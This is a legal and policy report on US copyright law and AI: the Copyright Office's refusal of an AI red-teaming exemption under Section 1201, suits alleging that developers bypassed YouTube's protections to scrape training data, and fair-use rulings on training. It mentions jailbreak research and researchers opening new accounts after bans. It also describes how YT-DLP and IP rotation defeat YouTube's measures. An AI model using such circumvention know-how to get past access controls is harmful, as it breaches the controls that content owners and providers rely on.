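The supporters also lacked examples of research that Section 1201 had stopped. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspended accounts. The artist Reid Southen lost his account with Midjourney, an image generator, after he published evidence that it reproduced protected images. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney closed those too and kept his fees. Perlmutter accepted that suspensions had hampered this work, but nobody in either case had threatened to sue under Section 1201. This is a demanding standard for showing deterrence, because abandoned projects leave few traces. She said that a specific legal threat was not essential, but she wanted some objective reason to fear a suit.

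She added that an exemption could do harm by implying that similar research without one was illegal. She also had doubts about authorising people to use companies' servers against the companies' wishes, partly because running a large model costs money. The Librarian, Carla Hayden, followed her recommendation in the rule that the Library of Congress (2024) published on October 28.

### Why the refusal was a partial win

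The Hacking Policy Council and NTIA had asked the Office to say so if the measures the Council listed were not access controls. The Office did so in detail, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called its reasoning "actually good news". The Center hosts the Hacking Policy Council, so it had an interest in presenting the result well, but the argument is sound. An exemption would have protected a defined group for three years, while the Office's reading suggests that no one ever needs an exemption to use common testing methods.

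The Office's opinion does not bind judges, however. Perlmutter confined her findings to the evidence she had, and after *Loper Bright* courts owe less deference to an agency's reading of a statute. The Ninth Circuit's ruling against the *World of Warcraft* bot could also be used against researchers, because many AI companies are based in that circuit. A company might make Blizzard's argument against a researcher who disguises automated queries to avoid detection. That argument would not be frivolous, although the live game was plainly a copyrighted work and a chatbot's answers may not be.

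Researchers face other risks however Section 1201 is interpreted. A researcher who breaks a company's terms of service can be sued for breach of contract. The company can also close her account without suing, which cuts off the access that the rest of her work depends on. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the federal computer-crime law, is a further risk, though a smaller one than it used to be. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to treat every breach of a computer-use policy as a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that academics would not break the Act by giving job websites false information, against the sites' terms, to test them for discrimination. The risk is greater for someone who returns after an explicit ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found a company liable for continuing to collect data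 from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and more than twenty co-authors, had proposed that AI developers make two commitments to address these risks. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who did safety research in good faith and disclosed their findings responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Developers could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualified, or offer an independent appeal against suspensions. The paper warned that legal protection alone would not stop suspensions, and Perlmutter quoted that warning as evidence against the exemption.

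The proposal addresses the actual obstacle better than any change to Section 1201 could, but it depends on the companies being examined, which could decline to join or withdraw if the findings embarrassed them. The Copyright Office cannot order access, though a statute could require it. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or other agencies might act, and NTIA endorsed the Librarian's view that Section 1201 is "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies".

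### Challenging the ban in court

A court could also strike down the ban. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, sued in 2016 with the engineer Andrew Huang and Huang's company, arguing that Section 1201 violated the First Amendment. Green wanted to publish a book explaining how to get around security systems, and Huang wanted to sell a device for editing encrypted video. EFF represented them in the case, *Green v. Department of Justice*.

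The government eventually conceded that Green's book would not break the law. In December 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to protect Huang while the case continued, because the law targeted what his code did rather than what it expressed. In August 2024 the same court rejected the plaintiffs' arguments that the ban was unconstitutional on its face and that the rulemaking held every three years was like a system in which speakers need an official's permission. Someone could still argue that the ban is unconstitutional as applied to her own work, but she would have to bring that case herself, and it could take years, since Green waited more than six to learn that his book was safe.

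### Whether the Copyright Office favours rights holders

The rulemaking relies on the Copyright Office to judge users' needs fairly, and Public Knowledge has long argued that the Office does not. In *Captured* (2016), the group accused the Office of systemic bias towards the entertainment industry, citing staff who had moved between the two and legal positions that courts later rejected. Public Knowledge regularly petitions for exemptions, so it has a stake in the argument.

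The Office responds that the statute limits its discretion. In 2024 it stressed that refusing an exemption was not a judgment on the merits of the activity, and that Congress could create permanent exemptions where the evidence fell short. It has urged Congress to do so for people with disabilities.

The 2024 record gives some support to both sides. NTIA wanted broader exemptions than the Register did for online teaching, industrial repair and software preservation as well as for AI research. A biased office could produce such a consistent pattern, but so could two agencies with different duties. The AI decision itself is poor evidence of capture, because an office bent on serving rights holders is unlikely to have written at length that Section 1201 does not reach second accounts, rate limits or most jailbreaks. The stronger complaint is about the burden of proof, which lets the side with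 more money win by pointing out gaps in the other side's evidence.

### The medical repair exemption and the 2027 round

The exemption for medical device repair has faced the strongest opposition so far. In 2021 the Librarian allowed people to bypass locks on the software in medical equipment to diagnose, maintain or repair it. This helped independent companies that compete with manufacturers for repair work. Two manufacturers' trade associations sued the Library of Congress, arguing that the repairers were infringing the manufacturers' copyrights.

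A federal judge held that courts could not review the exemption for medical device repair, but the D.C. Circuit reversed in June 2024 over a dissent by Judge Childs (Reid, *The Future of Copyright Rulemaking*). The case went back to the trial court, where Judge Howell upheld the exemption in July 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again*, 2025). The manufacturers appealed, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them on September 1, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Childs (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*, 2026). The panel found that the Library had reasonably concluded that the access the exemption allows was likely to be fair use (Mealey's, *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA*, 2026).

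Eight weeks later, the medical device repair exemption was in doubt again. On October 28, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) set out plans for the next round. The Office had received 43 petitions for renewal, and the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except this one. Opponents had raised objections that the Office considered meaningful, so it will treat the renewal as a new petition.

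The two decisions are consistent, because the judges asked whether the Library had acted reasonably in the past, while the Office must decide about the years after 2027. The current exemption remains in force until October 2027, but the repairers must now prove their case again, even though their side won the lawsuit. An opponent that can afford to object every three years can keep a competitor's legal position uncertain without ever winning, and a hospital or small repair company may hesitate to invest as a result.

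The Office has grouped the medical petition and the proposals for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, including Class 8, which covers the repair of products that run on software. Supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Petitions for new exemptions closed on August 24, 2026, so anyone who wants protection for a kind of AI research that nobody had proposed by then will have to wait for the round that takes effect in October 2030.

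## Section 1201 claims over scraped training data

The safety researchers who asked for an exemption in 2024 worried that AI companies might use Section 1201 against them. Since then, record labels, musicians, a publisher and YouTube creators have brought their own claims under the section, alleging that AI developers broke digital locks to collect training data. Federal judges have let most of the claims they have ruled on go forward.

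### Why plaintiffs chose Section 1201

An ordinary copyright suit over AI training concerns the copies a developer made, which the developer can defend as fair use. A Section 1201 claim concerns how the developer got the data. Even if a judge rules that training a model on a video is fair use, the developer may still have broken the law by bypassing the video's technical protections, because the Second Circuit refused in the DVD case to accept fair use as a defense to circumvention, and the Ninth Circuit does not require circumvention to be connected to infringement. In a court that does require that connection, a fair use ruling would probably defeat both claims.

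The owner of an American work usually has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, but people who post videos online often don't register them. When a group of creators sued ByteDance, TikTok's developer, the company argued in its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Complaint* (2026) that they had resorted to "a novel theory" because a copyright claim would run into missing registrations and fair use. The creators answered a similar point from OpenAI in Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), writing that neither obstacle applied because they had not claimed infringement. ByteDance is probably right about why the creators chose Section 1201, but their reason for choosing it is not a defence.

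### How scrapers get past YouTube's measures

YouTube lets anyone watch a video but does not give ordinary viewers the underlying file. Judge Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026) summarises how this works, as described by record labels in their suit against Suno, a company whose AI generates songs. Every video has two web addresses, one for the page that contains the player and another, which viewers never see, for the file it plays. YouTube scrambles the second address with a *rolling cipher*, a formula that it changes periodically. Saylor inferred that the player must unscramble the address to find and play the file.

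The creators who sued OpenAI describe four more measures in their brief. The file addresses expire quickly and work only for a particular viewing session. The player must also send a *proof-of-origin token*, cryptographic data showing that the request comes from a genuine YouTube player. These two measures and the cipher operate whenever anyone watches a video. The other two respond to suspicious behaviour. YouTube slows or blocks internet addresses that send too many requests, and shows some users a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve more easily than software can.

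According to the creators, the scraping starts with a public dataset. They name four that developers widely use to train video models, including HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M. These datasets list links, video identifiers and timestamps but contain no video, so a developer has to get the footage from YouTube. The creators allege that OpenAI did this with YT-DLP, a free program, or a similar program. YT-DLP reproduces the unscrambling step outside YouTube's player and saves the file. The creators also say that OpenAI switched to another IP address when YouTube blocked one.

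The plaintiffs' evidence varies widely. Suno admitted in a written discovery response in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio files from YouTube, and it named YT-DLP as one of its tools. The creators' suit against Nvidia relies on internal messages published by the news site 404 Media, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025). The case against OpenAI rests on inference. The company disclosed only that it trained its video generator, Sora, on "industry-standard machine learning datasets and web crawls", and the creators argue that those must have included the lists of YouTube links. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* makes a similar accusation about Amazon's video model, Nova Reel. Amazon replied that the creators had not linked Nova Reel to particular datasets and that the allegations were "entirely speculative", according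 to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.

### The suits by video makers

Ted Entertainment, the company behind the YouTube channel H3H3 Productions, has brought seven of these suits with the owners of two golf channels, Matt Fisher and Golfholics. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA anti-circumvention cases* (2026) lists all but the suit against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and notes that the six each make basically the same single claim. The plaintiffs also want to represent other creators.

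| Defendant | Filed | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | November 26, 2025 | Nvidia filed its reply brief seeking dismissal in May 2026 |
| Meta | December 23, 2025 | Suit still on the group's list in July 2026 |
| ByteDance | December 23, 2025 | Judge refused to dismiss on October 2, 2026 |
| Snap | January 23, 2026 | Judge refused to dismiss on August 19, 2026 |
| OpenAI | April 3, 2026 | Hearing on dismissal due on December 17, 2026 |
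| Apple | April 2026 | Judge refused to dismiss on October 9, 2026 |
| Amazon | By July 2026 | Amazon has asked a Seattle court to dismiss |

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley allowed a scraping suit against ByteDance to proceed (MediaPost, *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping*, 2026). A week later, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed a suit against Apple over YouTube scraping to proceed (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026).

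Other creators have tried the same approach. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026) records separate suits against Nvidia, Meta, Snap and the video-generator developer Runway within about a month. The plaintiffs withdrew the Nvidia suit after five days and the Meta suit after fifteen. A New York judge has since refused to dismiss a case against Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

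### What judges have ruled so far

The developers' clearest victory concerned robots.txt, a much weaker measure than YouTube's. It is a text file that lists the pages automated crawlers should leave alone. Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, CNET and PCMag, sued OpenAI for scraping its articles and alleged that OpenAI's crawler had ignored the robots.txt files on its websites. Judge Stein (2025) dismissed the Section 1201 claim in *Opinion & Order* on December 15, 2025.

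Stein, whose reasoning the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman quotes at length, compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler needs no key or password to get past the file, so ignoring it was not circumvention.

Ziff Davis tried to strengthen its claim by alleging that OpenAI's staff had found that obeying robots.txt hindered their work and had then reconfigured the crawler to ignore it. Stein refused the amendment three days after his first ruling because, even if that were true, the file stopped only crawlers whose makers had chosen to obey it. The ruling follows the statute closely, but it gives website owners who want protection under Section 1201 a reason to install a real barrier. Canadian publishers have made similar robots.txt claims against OpenAI in Ontario, where the law on digital locks resembles the American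 one. A judge there may consider Stein's opinion but does not have to follow it.

Claims based on YouTube's measures have fared better. On April 15, 2026, in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Uncharted Labs*, a New York judge let record labels pursue a Section 1201 claim against the developer of Udio, another AI music generator. Judge Hellerstein's *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) did not decide whether the rolling cipher was the kind of lock that Section 1201 protects against circumvention, because the labels' complaint did not explain the technology well enough. He left the question for a fuller record and told Udio it could raise its arguments again. In May he ruled the same way for independent musicians, whose claim covered Spotify as well as YouTube, but dismissed their claims under state consumer law and for making a derivative work, according to MLex's *US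 judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026).

Three more decisions went against developers in August. On August 18 Saylor allowed the labels to add their claim against Suno, and on August 19 the judge in the Snap case also ruled against the developer. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) explains that independent musicians' claim against Suno survived on August 20 on the reasoning Saylor had used for the labels.

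These rulings decide only whether a claim may proceed, so a plaintiff who wins one can still lose the case. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. None of these judges has found that a developer circumvented anything.

### Whether YouTube controls access or copying

Section 1201 does not ban the act of breaking a copy control, so the AI companies argue that YouTube's measures control only copying.

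The developers point out that anyone can watch these videos free and without a password. Nvidia's lawyers stressed that the creators do not dispute this, according to MLex's *Nvidia pushes to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping* (2026). Suno relied on the *Lexmark* printer case and its comparison to a house with an unlocked front door. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit applied the same reasoning to an oil-drilling database whose owner required a USB key to use one program, although anyone could open the database with another. OpenAI adds that Section 1201 protects access to a "work", and that a person who can watch a video already has access to the work, even without the file.

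The creators reply that YouTube does control access to its videos, but viewers don't notice because its player handles the control automatically. They compare YouTube to a DVD. In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had bypassed an access control by decrypting films with its own software, even though viewers could lawfully watch the same discs on a licensed player. The court also said that one measure could control both access and copying. The judge in the Snap case accepted that YouTube's barriers might be "modest" but found that "they are barriers nonetheless".

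Saylor found the DVD comparison persuasive. He wrote that, on Suno's reasoning, disc encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a player with every disc. That is a sound reading of the statute's loose definition, which does not depend on whether the authorised process is difficult or costs money.

The developers could still win on the facts. Saylor noted that YT-DLP might use a key that YouTube issues, which would not be circumvention, just as logging in with someone else's password is not. OpenAI says a sophisticated user can get the file's address through an ordinary browser. If so, its case looks more like the printer case than the DVD case. Engineers will have to testify about what the software did, and the answer could differ between protection measures and from year to year as YouTube changed its system.

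An appeals court may give some guidance first. Yout, a website that turns YouTube streams into downloadable files, sued the Recording Industry Association of America in 2020 for a ruling that its service was legal. A Connecticut judge ruled against it in 2022, and Yout appealed the next year with support from EFF and the software platform GitHub (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). The case was still pending in the Second Circuit in spring 2026, according to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*. The Second Circuit's decision will bind the New York judges hearing the Udio and Runway cases, but not judges in California or Massachusetts.

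The Snap ruling may also affect safety researchers. The judge accepted, for now, that blocking internet addresses and limiting request rates can be access controls. In 2024 the Copyright Office had doubted that researchers who evaded similar limits on chatbots were circumventing anything. Both positions can hold, since a chatbot's answers may not be copyrighted, but a company that wants to threaten a researcher now has a more useful precedent than it had then.

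### Whether the creators have suffered an injury

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a company's breach of a statute is not enough by itself, and that an intangible harm must closely resemble one that courts have traditionally recognised. In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026) argue that this requirement is the weak point of the new suits. All three are lawyers at Gibson Dunn and wrote the article as advice for defendants.

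The paper argues that the plaintiffs' main advantage, the separation of Section 1201 from infringement, could also weaken their claims. The Ninth Circuit separated the two partly because copyright owners had not historically had a right to control access. If so, a person who complains only of unauthorised access may have no traditional injury. The paper cites *Raw Story Media v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a New York judge dismissed a claim under Section 1202, the neighbouring ban on removing copyright information such as an author's name, because the plaintiffs had shown no actual harm.

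ByteDance made the same objection and added that the creators should raise any harm they did describe in an infringement suit. It also argued that the creators could not sue over the locks because the locks belonged to YouTube.

The law of trespass gives the creators a reasonable answer to the constitutional objection. Their brief against OpenAI quotes the D.C. Circuit's description of Section 1201 as a ban on "digital trespass", and common-law courts have long let landowners sue trespassers without proof of damage. On the question of who owns the locks, the statute lets anyone "injured by a violation" sue and does not expressly require the plaintiff to have installed them. The permission the creators gave YouTube may matter more, because the statute requires the locks to operate with the copyright owner's authority.

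Corley rejected ByteDance's attempt to end the case. She found that the creators had plausibly alleged that they were harmed and that ByteDance circumvented at least some of YouTube's measures, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Her ruling weakens the standing objection, but it does not bind other judges, and ByteDance can contest the injury again once there is evidence about it.

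### What the damages could come to

If a developer bypassed YouTube's technical measures to download one million videos, and a court counted each download as one act of circumvention, statutory damages would range from $200 million, at the minimum of $200 per act, to $2.5 billion, at the maximum of $2,500.

At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, damages for copyright infringement of one million works would total $750 million. But for a creator who never registered a copyright, Section 1201 may be the only way to win a large award.

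The total depends on what counts as one act. A developer might download a video twice for two datasets, or download it once and cut it into ten clips. Its lawyers might argue that writing one program to defeat the cipher was a single act, however many files the program fetched. The total also depends on whether a judge lets the plaintiffs represent other creators. At one act per video, a creator suing alone over 500 videos could win between $100,000 and $1.25 million, which Nvidia could easily afford. The Ninth Circuit has also held in a 2022 case about automated phone calls that statutory damages can add up to an unconstitutionally large sum. Still, a developer facing even a modest chance of losing $200 million has good reason to settle.

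### What a lab could do to comply

The safest course is to get the file from someone entitled to supply it. A creator who licenses a video can send the original, so the developer has no technical protection to bypass. Copying material from ordinary web pages without technical barriers also raises no Section 1201 problem, even if the site owner has used robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, though the copying may still infringe copyright.

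For anything else, a developer would need to check how its software gets access to the material. It should avoid programs that imitate a website's media player, switch IP addresses to escape a block or solve CAPTCHAs. It should also treat a dataset of links as a list of files that need legal clearance, because whoever downloads them performs the act that the law forbids.

Hiring someone else to scrape does not reliably protect an AI company from a Section 1201 claim. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells scraped search results, and Perplexity, an AI search company, for getting past SearchGuard, the system Google uses to keep automated queries out of its search engine. On July 31, 2026, a New York judge let the claim against Perplexity proceed because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the terms of the searches and ran the queries itself, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi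 LLC* (2026). SearchGuard could count as an access control even though anyone can search Google.

Good records would also help. OpenAI argues that some of YouTube's measures may not have existed when it retrieved the videos. A log of each file's source, date, download method and permission could settle that kind of dispute, but it could also prove the plaintiff's case, so a developer's lawyers may not want one. Better practice now would not remove liability for earlier downloads, although plaintiffs generally have only three years to sue.

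None of these steps would make the resulting model much safer. A developer that paid for every video would end up with roughly the same model as one that scraped them. Section 1201 depends on whether a lock protects the material, and dangerous knowledge often has no lock. A virology paper in an open archive may have none, even though YouTube puts five on ordinary videos such as golf lessons. Most of these suits also concern models that generate video or music, which are not the main source of concern about weapons or loss of control.

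The records could have some safety value, because a developer that knows where each item came from can more easily remove hazardous material, find out whether test questions leaked into the training data, or trace files that an attacker planted. But Section 1201 does not require anyone to keep such records, and a developer could comply by buying licences in bulk without looking at what the files contain.

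## Copyright infringement suits: a price on training data or a stop

A developer can avoid a Section 1201 claim by using material that has no digital lock, but training software still has to copy a text to process it, and copyright owners can sue for infringement over unauthorised copying. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counted 138 American copyright suits against AI companies by August 29, 2026, including the Section 1201 cases. If judges decided that training required every copyright owner's permission, those owners would control something the whole industry needs. By early November 2026 no American judge had ruled that way against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. The one very large payment, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors, was for pirated copies and not for training on them.

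### Three points where a developer can be liable

Suppose a developer downloads a novel from a pirate website and trains a model on it, and the model later outputs a chapter for a user. The novelist could sue over the download, the training and the output, and a judge could rule differently on each.

The developer's options also differ. If it got its books unlawfully, it can buy copies. If its model reproduces copyrighted text, it can filter the model's answers. But if it needs permission to train, it must find and pay the owner of each work or leave that work out.

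Leaving work out of the training data may make a general-purpose model much harder to build. Anthropic told a court that building one required it to collect essentially all the text publicly available on the web, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Anthropic made the claim to defend itself, but Matthew Sag, a law professor who studies copyright and AI, makes a similar point about licensing. Collective licences work for millions of rights, as with songs, but he thinks they won't scale to the billions in a training set. If both are right, training is the only one of the three points where copyright could stop frontier work rather than make it more expensive.

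### The four fair use factors

Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. Section 107 of the Copyright Act requires judges to weigh four factors together.

The purpose and character of the use is the factor that has helped developers most. Judges ask whether the copying is *transformative*, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan whole books for a search engine that showed users only short snippets. The Supreme Court held in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) that a judge must examine the specific use the owner complains about, so it matters whether training and output count as one use or two.

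Judges also consider the nature of the work, since copyright protects a novel more strongly than a list of facts. Another factor is how much of the work the defendant copied. Developers copy whole works, but *Authors Guild* shifted attention to how much of the work reaches the public.

The last factor is the effect on the market for the work. A pirated film harms that market because people watch it instead of buying a ticket. A harsh review may also reduce sales, but courts do not count that loss because the review does not substitute for the film.

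Three trial judges have applied these factors to AI training and ruled on fair use. The table shows which side each factor favoured.

| Factor | *Bartz v. Anthropic*, training only | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross |
| Amount used | Anthropic | Meta | Ross |
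| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

In all three cases, the side that won on purpose and market effect won the ruling.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: fair training, unlawful library

Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic had built a permanent digital library to use in training its Claude models. It downloaded some seven million books from pirate collections, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Court rules Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train AI is fair use*. It also spent millions of dollars on printed books, many second-hand, which it scanned and destroyed.

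Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on each use separately on June 23, 2025. He found the training highly transformative. He reasoned that people read books, remember them and draw on them when they write, and nobody expects them to pay each time. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies or close imitations of their books. They complained that Claude would help people write competing books, but Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write has the same effect, and copyright does not protect authors from it.

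Alsup also approved the scanning, because Anthropic had paid for each printed book and replaced it with a single digital copy. But he held that the later training did not excuse the pirated library, which Anthropic had meant to keep permanently, including files it might never use for training. He left the damages for a trial.

Under this ruling, a developer that buys one copy of a book may scan it and train on it without asking the author.

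### *Kadrey v. Meta*: the market dilution theory

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had also taken their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use* explains that Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative but disagreed with him on two points.

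The first concerned piracy. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training, so the fact that the copies were pirated did not defeat its fair use defence. The facts differed a little, since Anthropic had wanted a general library as well as training data, but the two judges would probably have disagreed anyway.

The second disagreement matters more for the industry. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but experts could not get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, which Chhabria rejected as circular. Anyone who relies on fair use could have paid a fee instead, so counting the unpaid fee as harm would make the market factor favour the owner every time.

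Chhabria thought a third argument, *market dilution*, could have won. It holds that a model harms authors by helping people flood the market with competing books, even if none of those books copies protected text. Readers would still want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, he reasoned, but a mass of machine-written alternatives could ruin the market for lesser-known biographies. He expected that in many cases developers would have to pay for training. The thirteen authors had barely raised the point and had offered no useful evidence of dilution, so Meta won.

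In a July summary of the cases, University of Utah law professor Contreras (2026) attributed the result to "poor lawyering." The authors who sued did not get an early appeal on fair use, and other issues remain for trial.

Section 107 gives dilution some support because it refers to the "effect" on the market without limiting the kind of effect. But precedent favours Alsup's view. Chhabria acknowledged that indirect dilution had never decided a case, and copyright has never let one romance novelist sue another just for competing. The theory would also be hard to prove, since an author would need evidence that AI-written books reduced sales and that the model could not have produced those books without training on copyrighted ones.

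### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: copying a competitor

Only one of the three rulings went against a developer, and it concerned a much simpler product. Ross Intelligence, founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto, built a search engine for lawyers. When a user typed a legal question, it returned passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns.

To train its program, Ross hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took many of the questions from headnotes on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. A headnote is an editor's short statement of a point of law in a case, and Westlaw links it to the relevant passage. The writers usually graded that passage "great", so Ross's program learned from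 the matches that Westlaw's editors had made.

Judge Stephanos Bibas compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions. He ruled in February 2025 that no reasonable juror could deny that the writers had copied 2,243 of them, and that the copying was not fair use. This was the first American ruling on whether using copyrighted works to train AI is fair use, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*.

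Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and lost on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a "highly similar" purpose as a would-be direct competitor. Ross had advertised against Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

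The judges limited the ruling's reach. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it created no new expression. A chatbot trained on billions of documents has far more purposes than Westlaw, so the ruling does not settle whether a general-purpose developer may train on the same headnotes.

Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test the reasoning in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gave the rights holders' view for the Copyright Alliance. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's treatment of fair use and *merger*, the rule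 that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The criticism on merger has some force, since Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the language of the opinions they summarise, and a point of law can be restated accurately in only so many ways.

The ruling is most useful to plaintiffs whose customers use an AI product in place of theirs. Bibas also went further than the California judges by counting harm to a potential market for AI training data, which Chhabria rejected as circular. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* reports that Thomson Reuters pressed this argument on appeal and stressed that it had refused Ross a licence. Thomson Reuters was therefore using copyright to block a rival's use of its material, not to charge for it.

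### What Anthropic paid

Alsup allowed the *Bartz* plaintiffs to represent other copyright owners in July 2025, which expanded the case from three authors' books to hundreds of thousands. The parties settled the next month for $1.5 billion.

The settlement covers about 482,000 works, far fewer than the roughly seven million files Anthropic downloaded, because many files were duplicates and many others did not qualify. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number, and its owner had to have registered it with the Copyright Office in time to claim statutory damages. The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees, and authors and publishers generally share that sum.

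The table shows statutory damages for the qualifying works, using both the ordinary range and the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. It does the same for all the pirated files, as a theoretical limit.

| Award per work | 482,000 qualifying works | 7 million pirated files |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $362 million | $5.25 billion |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | $210 billion |
| $150,000 | $72 billion | $1.05 trillion |

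No court could have awarded a trillion dollars, because the law allows only one damages award per work and most of the files did not qualify. The realistic worst case was $72 billion. Anthropic paid about 2% of that, which was about four times the minimum.

On September 2, 2025, three days before the authors' lawyers made the $1.5 billion sum public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement equaled 11.5% of that funding round and less than 1% of the company's value, but nearly four months of revenue at the $5 billion annual rate Anthropic reported that summer. The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025) lists four instalments: $300 million in October 2025, $300 million on final approval, $450 million in September 2026 and $450 million a year later.

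The settlement was a price Anthropic paid for piracy rather than for training data. It did not stop the company from training new models, and under Alsup's ruling the company could go on buying and scanning books. Buying one copy of each of the 482,000 books at $20 would have cost less than $10 million. The settlement cost more than 150 times as much, which gives developers a strong reason to buy their books, but buying them would still be a tiny part of the cost of a frontier model.

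A company without investors on that scale might have gone bankrupt, and even the minimum award of $362 million would ruin most start-ups. Damages that a leading laboratory can pay can therefore keep a new competitor out of the market.

The settlement also set no legal precedent. It released claims over Anthropic's past copying but gave the company no licence for the future, and it did not cover what Claude produces. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not its models.

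### Why judges have not stopped training

Copyright owners can ask a court to order an infringer to stop, as well as asking for money. Universal Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over the lyrics of at least 500 songs, and asked Judge Eumi Lee to bar the company from training on their lyrics while the case continued.

Lee refused the publishers' request in March 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported that she found it too broad and that they had not shown "irreparable harm", meaning harm that money cannot repair. Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all* quotes her main objection, which was that the publishers wanted her to define a licensing market for AI training before any court had settled whether training was fair use.

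Her ruling creates a problem for any owner who wants to stop a training run. The best evidence that training harms the market for a work may be that other developers pay for similar works. But if a market price exists, a judge can award that amount, so the harm is no longer irreparable and the case for an order to stop is weaker. Owners who refuse to license to anyone, as Thomson Reuters refused Ross, have a better argument for an order, but a newspaper or record label that has already sold licences to AI companies will struggle to show that its harm is irreparable.

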